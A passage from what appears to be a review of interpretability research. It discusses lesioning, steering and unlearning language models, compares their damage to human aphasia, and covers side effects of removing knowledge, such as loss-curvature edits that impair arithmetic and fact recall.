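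The comparison between the two syndromes gives weaker evidence of separate abilities. In OLMoE, lesions to the Wernicke parts lowered the AQ faster than lesions to the Broca parts, while in OLMo the two curves converged. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts separate the syndromes better. But the AQ is a total score, so a faster drop shows that one lesion was more severe without showing that the two damaged different abilities.

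The evidence for distinct types of damage therefore consists mostly of a few example answers. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE without its Broca experts replied only "Yes", and OLMo without its Wernicke neurons replied "You are not an AI model." A separate classifier assigned 80 to 95% of outputs to the intended syndrome, but those outputs came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the lesioned models.

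The grammar tests give a little more support. The researchers switched off one part at a time and measured the effect on BLiMP's grammatical contrasts. Broca-linked parts mattered more than Wernicke-linked ones for argument structure, the rules about which nouns a verb needs. The two sets of experts in OLMoE had fairly distinct profiles, while the two sets of neurons in OLMo seemed to have much the same profile.

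### Does removing an expert remove a skill?

Models often perform nearly as well without the experts their router selects, which makes experts less useful lesion targets than they would be if each held its own skill. OLMoE uses eight experts per token in each layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of them, one layer at a time, starting with those the router weighted most. The median rise in loss was negligible, below 0.02, at every layer tested. In the last layer, however, the average rise was 0.43, enough to multiply perplexity by about 1.5, because loss rose sharply on a minority of tokens.

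This makes the damage in the aphasia study look surprisingly large for a lesion of about 20 experts. One possible reason is that the study's main results come from overwriting the experts' weights with random numbers, so each damaged expert adds noise to the vector instead of adding nothing.

Removing a single expert can make a particular word less likely. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. To show the loss of a medical skill, the harm would also have to appear on other medical prompts and not on non-medical ones. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) made a similar comparison with 64 new prompts for each of several concepts, such as religion and clock time. Removing an expert linked to the concept did not reliably do more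 harm than removing a matched expert that was not. The clock-time test may have hidden some harm because time words started at a probability of 99.98%, and other experts may also have compensated for the missing one.

The best evidence for specialized experts concerns single facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds the experts that supply an answer by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching these experts off broke the answer more often than switching off random ones, by a margin of more than 40% in GLM-4.5-Air and about 30% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. As a control, the study switched off the experts chosen for a different question, which did only 2 to 3% more harm than switching off random ones, so the method had rarely picked experts that every question needs.

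Neurons within the experts may be better targets than whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for a domain and zeroed the top 10% in six models. Without the code neurons, the models scored at most 0.4% on two programming benchmarks, and without either set of mathematics neurons they scored at most 1.06% on GSM8K. Removing the 10% of neurons that mattered least to any domain lowered scores by less than five points. The code neurons are necessary for code, but removing that many of them may also harm mathematics. In the four-domain study, removing only 5% of neurons substantially harmed performance in other domains.

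Some parts of a model are necessary for almost everything it does, though the clearest examples are neurons rather than experts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which disabling a handful of neurons left a model producing only repetitive noise. It therefore treats such noise as a separate category, so that a search for aphasia-like damage doesn't just find the neurons whose loss breaks the model.

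### Lesions against steering

The study used a classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier labels a text as healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, or "model scrambles", meaning output that no patient would produce.

The researchers then searched for attention heads whose removal makes a model's story resemble a chosen type of aphasia. They ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier then gave that type. Next they ablated heads together in that order until the probability passed 50%, then restored every head they could while keeping it above 50%. The search succeeded for 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target type. Ablating one set of 101 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat reduced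 its Cinderella story to fragments, although the model still answered that it knew the story.

The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily. In a typical pair, 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, and the overlap across all pairs was three times the chance level. If removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too.

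When the lesioned models told the other story or answered new prompts, the classifier found the intended aphasia type in only 1 of 184 answers. The models were still impaired on these new tests. They typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models, and their probability of giving the right answer on two MMLU subjects fell by more than half. The aphasia type was therefore probably a product of the search, which judged every set of heads by a single story.

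Steering changes a model's behavior without removing any part of it. For each layer, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over patients' transcripts and subtracted the average over healthy speakers' transcripts. Adding a multiple of this difference to the vectors as the model writes pushes its text towards the patients' style. Two human experts judged answers to prompts that had not been used to choose the layer or steering strength. An answer counted if either expert recognized the type of aphasia.

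| Steered towards | Answers | Sounded like Broca's | Sounded like Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke's | 77 | 13 | 44 |

By the classifier's count, the type carried over to 67 of 153 new answers with steering, and to 1 of 139 with lesions of the same models.

The crossover in the table is between styles of speech rather than abilities. A model that has learned what both kinds of speech look like can imitate either, including Wernicke's aphasia, while all its parts still work. The two steering directions were also close to parallel, with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means identical directions), so each mostly pushed the model towards impaired speech in general. Steering also doesn't reverse the lesions. Removing the type's direction from a lesioned model changed the impaired story in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new stories were scrambled, and removing random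 directions worked almost as often.

### Matching the naming errors of 278 patients

Picture naming allows a more exact comparison because clinicians have long sorted naming errors into types. A patient shown a butterfly may say "moth" (a semantic error), "buttercup" (a formal error, a real word that only sounds similar), "dragonfly" (a mixed error), "table" (an unrelated error), an invented word such as "flitterfly" (a neologism), or nothing.

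*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-weight model that takes images as well as text, with 278 stroke patients on naming a standard set of 175 pictures. Each lesion multiplied a share of the weights in one layer by random factors. The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share and noise level, each with 50 random draws. For 97.8% of patients, at least one lesioned copy matched the patient's number of responses in six or more of the seven categories (the six error types and correct names), within the variation that patients show when they take the test twice.

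With 200,000 damaged copies to choose from, a close match is not surprising. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination but took the median over the random draws, the share of patients matched fell to 55.8%. A stricter test compared five randomly drawn lesions with five artificial profiles, in which each category kept its usual range of counts but lost its relationship to the others. The real lesions matched 34.9% of patients and the artificial profiles 25.8%. On the looser criterion of five categories, the two did equally well. The models' errors therefore combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but most of the matches come from searching through many damaged copies. Restricting the damage to units that were especially active during naming changed the match rate by only about one point, so the result does not depend on damaging particular language units.

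Formal errors never exceeded about 8% of the model's responses on average, even in the most susceptible layer, but made up 38% of responses in patients whose main errors were formal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does not look up words by their sound.

The follow-up *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction based on this failure by comparing the kinds of error that the model and 88 patients made on the same pictures. Six of eight response types correlated across pictures, at 0.32 to 0.50, while formal errors (0.11) and neologisms unrelated to the target (0.08) did not. Shared difficulty may explain much of the agreement, since both the model and the patients struggled with words such as "stethoscope". Excluding missing responses, the model's most frequent error on a picture was never the patients' most frequent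 one. The division between response types that correlated and those that did not is also less sharp than the averages suggest, because formal errors reached a correlation of 0.27 when the damage was in layer 19. Most importantly, although the study separates errors that resemble patients' from errors that don't, it does not separate two abilities within the model, because the model, according to the researchers, never had a stage for assembling sounds.

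### From a model's errors to a map of the brain

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used data from 214 patients to fit equations that predict the amount of damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's naming errors. For patients left out of the fitting, the equations explained at most 26% of the variation in damage in any region. The researchers then applied the same equations to the errors of damaged LLaVA copies to produce a hypothetical brain injury for each copy.

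The imaginary injuries matched the real injuries of the five patients with the most similar errors better than those of five random patients in 67% of 1,987 cases, where chance would give 50%. On a sentence-completion test with 184 patients, the figure was 68%. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. Copies that made mostly semantic errors mapped to the brain's ventral stream, which links words to meanings, and copies that made mostly sound-based errors mapped to the dorsal stream, which handles speech sounds.

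That last division comes from the patient data. The researchers fitted the equations to patients whose semantic errors went with ventral damage, so the equations would predict a ventral injury for any list of mostly semantic errors, even a randomly generated one. They chose the five comparison patients for having the same errors, and took them from the group used to fit the equations. No step requires the model's layers to resemble the brain. Fridriksson and colleagues accept part of this, and write that a match does not imply "independent rediscovery of neuroanatomical organization by the model". Running made-up error profiles through the same procedure would show how much of the 67% depends on using a language model.

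The useful question is whether damage to particular layers reliably produces particular errors, and two studies of the same model disagree about the effect of damaging the early layers. Fridriksson and colleagues found that layers 1 to 5 were fairly robust. Yang and colleagues found that the early layers were the most fragile, with an average accuracy of 20% when they damaged the first layer and 72% when they damaged the last. The studies may have used different amounts of noise.

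### What a likeness to a syndrome adds

Even in humans, aphasia syndromes are an uncertain guide to which abilities are separate. A stroke destroys whatever tissue a blocked artery supplies, so two symptoms may occur together because their brain regions are neighbors, not because they share a mechanism. Models have no blood supply that would group symptoms this way. The absence of classical syndromes in Roll's outputs is therefore no evidence that a model's language abilities are inseparable, and finding one would not show that they are separate.

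A lesioned model's resemblance to an aphasia patient is stronger evidence when researchers predict it in advance, because they can then check whether the syndrome's pattern of lost and spared abilities appears. They could have tested the Broca and Wernicke lesions this way by scoring speech and comprehension separately on new prompts. If one lesion had impaired speech more and the other had impaired comprehension more, that would have counted as a double dissociation, whether or not either model sounded like a patient.

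The closest resemblance to aphasia comes from the work on copying heads, which was not designed to imitate patients. The model paraphrased sentences instead of repeating them, rather like a person with conduction aphasia. This likeness makes the result easier to describe, but the evidence for two abilities is that ablating the concept heads had the opposite effect.

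## Removing knowledge on purpose and the side effects of unlearning

In most lesion studies, researchers damage part of a model and then test which abilities suffer. In unlearning, they first choose the knowledge that the model should lose, then change the weights until the model stops showing it, while trying to keep everything else intact. Developers are interested in unlearning because it could let them remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge without training a new model.

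### Training a model to forget

The usual approach needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should no longer know, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize

objective = loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set,

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the loss on the forget set up while it holds the loss on the retain set down. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5:

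| Text | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (forget set) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| History and sport (retain set) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Medicine (in neither set) | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Objective | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The objective has improved even though the model is slightly worse at history and sport. It is also clearly worse at medicine, but that doesn't affect the objective because medicine is in neither set.

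*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies the loss on each token of the forget set by *p*^α, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If α is 1, a token the model predicts with 90% confidence counts nine times as much as one it predicts with 10%, so training concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal vectors in random directions when the model processes forget text and holds them in place when it processes retain text.

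### Why the side effects are informative

Unlike pruning, unlearning trains the model to keep other abilities by penalizing damage to them, measured on a retain set. If it removes one ability and leaves another intact, this shows that training can separate the two, but not that they were separate before. Suppose the same 100 neurons supply facts about viruses and facts about vaccines. While training raises the loss on virus text, it can also adjust other weights so that answers about vaccines no longer depend on those neurons. The edited model then knows about vaccines but not viruses, even though the two abilities shared neurons before the edit. Unlearned knowledge is also sometimes hidden rather than removed, and can return after a little further training. In that case, the edit has separated the abilities in the model's answers but not in its weights.

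Damage to other abilities that occurs despite the retain set is better evidence about the original model, because it suggests that the target knowledge shares something with those abilities. To test this assumption, Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. For 20% to 100% of training, biology articles could change only a small reserved set of weights in five of the models. This made those models' vectors for biology text more distinct from their vectors for other text. The researchers then used the same three methods to unlearn biology in all six models.

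At the same level of forgetting, the models whose biology knowledge was most distinct from other topics suffered about a quarter as much damage on other text as the ordinary model did, under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under the third method, the ordinary model's damage was only about 1.3 times as large, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other things besides how much biology shares with other topics.

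The unlearning method matters even more. RMU did roughly a hundred times less damage to other text than the third method, so leak sizes can be compared only within one method. A leak may also just mean that the edit harmed the whole model, so it is more useful to compare damage close to the target with damage far from it.

### Damage near the target and far from it

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from unlearning at many distances from the target topic. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that test for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and reduced it to 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. For "Influenza B virus", influenza A ranks in the top ten, rhinovirus between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles ranked below 500th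 are mostly unrelated, such as one on lists of films. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five questions about each article, for a total of about 353,000 different questions.

The ripple effect at distance *x* is the average drop in accuracy on topics at that distance:

ripple(*x*) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after).

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. All eight did the most damage close to the target, and accuracy recovered with distance from the target under nearly all of them. The recovery was smooth under a method that trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge. Two others, a variant of the objective above and a method that trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier reports had scored the same edited models on MMLU and found little harm.

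The results also suggest that some of the forgetting was superficial. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the most closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. If so, the survival of related topics is not evidence that the model stores them separately.

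Another problem is that the right answer is B or C in 82% of the generated questions. The paper argues that this doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after unlearning, because both versions answer the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letters the model prefers. A damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered D would score 8%. Wang and Bagci found a similar drift in the yes/no answers of compressed models.

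In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied what the model had to forget. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic, for 100 sets in all. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three algorithms, and measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages on the same topic, and on passages on the other nine topics.

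On average, damage fell with distance from the forget set (the text to be unlearned) for every model and algorithm, but it did not disappear on other topics. Its size depended heavily on the algorithm. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and has no term for preserving other knowledge, multiplied perplexity on the forget set by about 5 in Llama and 13 in Qwen. The other two algorithms, a gentler relative of gradient ascent and one that trains the model to copy its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target words, multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65.

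For gradient ascent on Llama, the researchers also gave the model a multiple-choice quiz on the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity exaggerates the loss of knowledge here, since it rose fivefold while quiz scores fell by only 9 points. The side effects on the quiz were also similar for the same topic (a loss of 3.6 points) and other topics (2.8 points), so most of the unintended damage was general and reveals little about what any two topics share.

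The two milder algorithms give better evidence. For these, Su and colleagues averaged the Llama results into a grid of ten forgotten topics by ten tested topics. Perplexity rose consistently more where the forgotten and tested topics were the same. Given two topics, forgetting either one therefore harmed it more than forgetting the other did, which is a double dissociation between topics. This shows that knowledge of different subjects does not rest entirely on the same weights. It does not show that different kinds of ability are separate, because every topic was tested by predicting encyclopedia text. Some forget sets also did broad damage, and some topics were vulnerable to almost any forget set.

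Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. The strongest predictor was the distance between the forget passages and the test passages, as measured by a small separate model. This fits another finding from RippleBench, that the curves were nearly identical when Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with one or two of the methods on three other families of models. Either different models store related topics in similarly overlapping ways, or the shape of the curve comes mostly from the unlearning method.

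Overlap also seems to limit unlearning in practice. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard methods work when the target is isolated, like the biographies of invented authors in one benchmark, but do more harm in fields where dangerous knowledge is close to useful knowledge.

### Removing facts and keeping reasoning

An early study tried to separate the two abilities that lesion studies most often contrast. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, set out to delete hundreds of thousands of facts without harming reasoning, on the hypothesis that the two are separable. They edited the feed-forward stage of a few layers, where earlier work had located factual knowledge. If *K*(target) holds the inputs that a layer receives when the model is about to state one of the unwanted facts, and *K* holds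 its inputs on ordinary text, the method looks for the weight change Δ that

maximizes ‖Δ*K*(target)‖² while keeping ‖Δ*K*‖² / ‖*K*‖² ≤ β.

The double bars stand for the overall size of the numbers inside them. The edit changes the layer's output as much as possible for the unwanted facts, while β caps the change for everything else.

The largest test used 332,036 facts from Wikipedia. Before the edit, GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, could recall 26,896 of them, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, could recall 40,182. The table shows how many of these facts each model could still recall after the edit, along with its reasoning score. In reverse training, the researchers raised the loss on the facts.

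| Model | Edit | Facts still known | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | None | 100% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL | Knowledge washing | 19.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT2-XL | Reverse training | 0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-J | None | 100% | 65.6% |
| GPT-J | Knowledge washing | 13.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-J | Reverse training | 0% | 16.7% |

The reasoning score averages three tests. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice with four options, and in LAMBADA the model must supply the last word of a passage. Guessing would score about (25 + 25 + 0) / 3 = 16.7%, so the models did no better than chance after reverse training. After correction for chance, knowledge washing preserved 92% of GPT2-XL's reasoning score and 96% of GPT-J's.

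However, these tests are a poor measure of reasoning apart from knowledge, since ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT2-XL on 1,000 Wikipedia facts that they had not tried to remove. Its score fell from 0.085 before any edit to 0.074 after the largest one, a loss of 13%. That is not much worse than the 8% loss in reasoning, and the starting score was so low that the difference could be noise. The edit therefore separated a list of particular facts from the model's other abilities, including its knowledge of other facts.

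The separation between factual knowledge and reasoning also weakened as the unlearning strength β increased. On another set of facts, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.5 cut the share of facts that GPT2-XL retained from 43% to 13% to 2%. Its reasoning score fell from 50.6% to 48.3% to 38.5%.

### Loss curvature

In the studies above, the researchers chose which knowledge to remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited models to stop them reciting their training text, but the edit also impaired factual recall and arithmetic. Because the edit was not aimed at those abilities, their impairment is better evidence of how the model works than a deliberate removal would be.

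The method depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A change can alter many weights at once, and the proportions in which it alters them define its direction. In a trained model, a small change of size ε in a given direction raises the loss by roughly ½ × curvature × ε². A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100.

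Earlier work had found that the loss is sharply curved around a memorized example, since reciting a passage word for word depends on precise weights. But each memorized passage depends on different directions. Suppose a researcher measures curvature on 1,000 passages, and the model has memorized the first:

| Direction | Curvature on passage 1 | Curvature on each other passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
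| Used for all text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Used only to recite passage 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

The direction that matters most for reciting passage 1 has the lower average curvature, so deleting directions with a low average should remove recitation and preserve the directions the model uses for most text.

A weight matrix has far too many directions to measure one by one, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation from 2015 called K-FAC. For one matrix *W*, it works as follows:

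1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each token, record the numbers that enter the matrix and the gradients on its output side, which say how the loss would change if each output changed.
2. Find the main patterns in the inputs, *v*(1), *v*(2) and so on, and the strength μ of each. Do the same for the gradients, which gives patterns *u*(1), *u*(2) and so on, with strengths λ. (In mathematical terms, these are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices.)
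3. Pair every output pattern with every input pattern. Each pair is one direction in the weights, and its curvature is approximately λ(*i*) × μ(*j*).
4. Rewrite *W* as a sum of these pairs, each multiplied by the amount of it that *W* contains.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the output strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total means keeping only the first pair.

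Merullo and colleagues applied the 60% rule to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They chose which directions to delete without a forget set, but used memorized passages to choose the layers. They compared this edit with a standard unlearning method, BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which individual weights to switch off. The two edits raised perplexity by similar amounts, from 19.0 to 22.8 and 23.6 respectively.

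| Test | Intact | Low-curvature directions deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| PopQA (closed-book) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA (open-book) | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
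| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

Both edits nearly stopped the model from reciting training passages. Deleting the low-curvature directions also lowered its scores by about a sixth on closed-book TriviaQA, a quarter on PopQA and a third on GSM8K, while its scores on open-book questions and logic hardly changed.

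Difficulty does not explain this pattern well. The intact model scored about the same on TriviaQA with and without a passage, but the edit lowered its score by 13 points without one and 4 with one. Jin's team found the same order under weight pruning, but their open-book test was much easier. The logical deduction problems were harder for the intact model than GSM8K, yet the edit did not lower its score on them. Long answers don't explain the pattern either. The model also wrote out its steps for the Boolean expressions, which ask whether a statement such as "not True and False" is true, and it scored higher on those after the edit.

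### Arithmetic falls with the facts

After the edit, the model lost a larger share of its score on mathematics than on closed-book questions. If the edit had separated knowledge from reasoning, arithmetic should have survived along with logic. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at 26%.

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same solution as the intact one up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Qwen made the same kind of mistake after Nepal's team removed its layer 23. A benchmark such as GSM8K therefore tests at least two abilities that damage can separate, setting up the problem and calculating the answer.

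Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need weight directions that little other text uses. They also acknowledge that these directions could hold a precise and sophisticated method. A summary by Goodfire, the company where they work, *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, describes a spectrum from pure memorization to logical reasoning, with arithmetic and fact recall in between.

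The researchers also tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as which city is a country's largest. Accuracy changed by only a few points for the most common relations but fell by 78% for one of the rarest, the chief executive of a company. Common facts survived about as well as logic, while rare ones did worse than arithmetic. The method should produce roughly this pattern whatever the abilities are, because a direction that few passages use has a low average curvature by definition. The edit may therefore mainly separate what the model does often from what it does rarely.

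The two edited copies of OLMo-2 also come close to a double dissociation. The copy edited with BalancedSubnet scored 16 points higher on GSM8K than the copy given the curvature edit. On a test of whether sentences about athletes are plausible, the curvature copy scored higher, at 83.2% against 66.4%. But the sports test shows the widest gap in that direction among 27 tests, and the BalancedSubnet copy sometimes answered ordinary prompts by repeating the word "measure". Its low sports score may reflect broken output rather than a lost ability.

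Arithmetic and fact recall failed together under the curvature edit, but they could still rely on separate sets of rarely used directions, both of which the edit deleted. Results from removing single layers favor this explanation, because some layers were critical for mathematics but much less important for TriviaQA. Researchers could test it in OLMo-2 by deleting only the low-curvature directions most active on arithmetic problems, then only those most active on factual questions, and checking whether each deletion spares the other ability.
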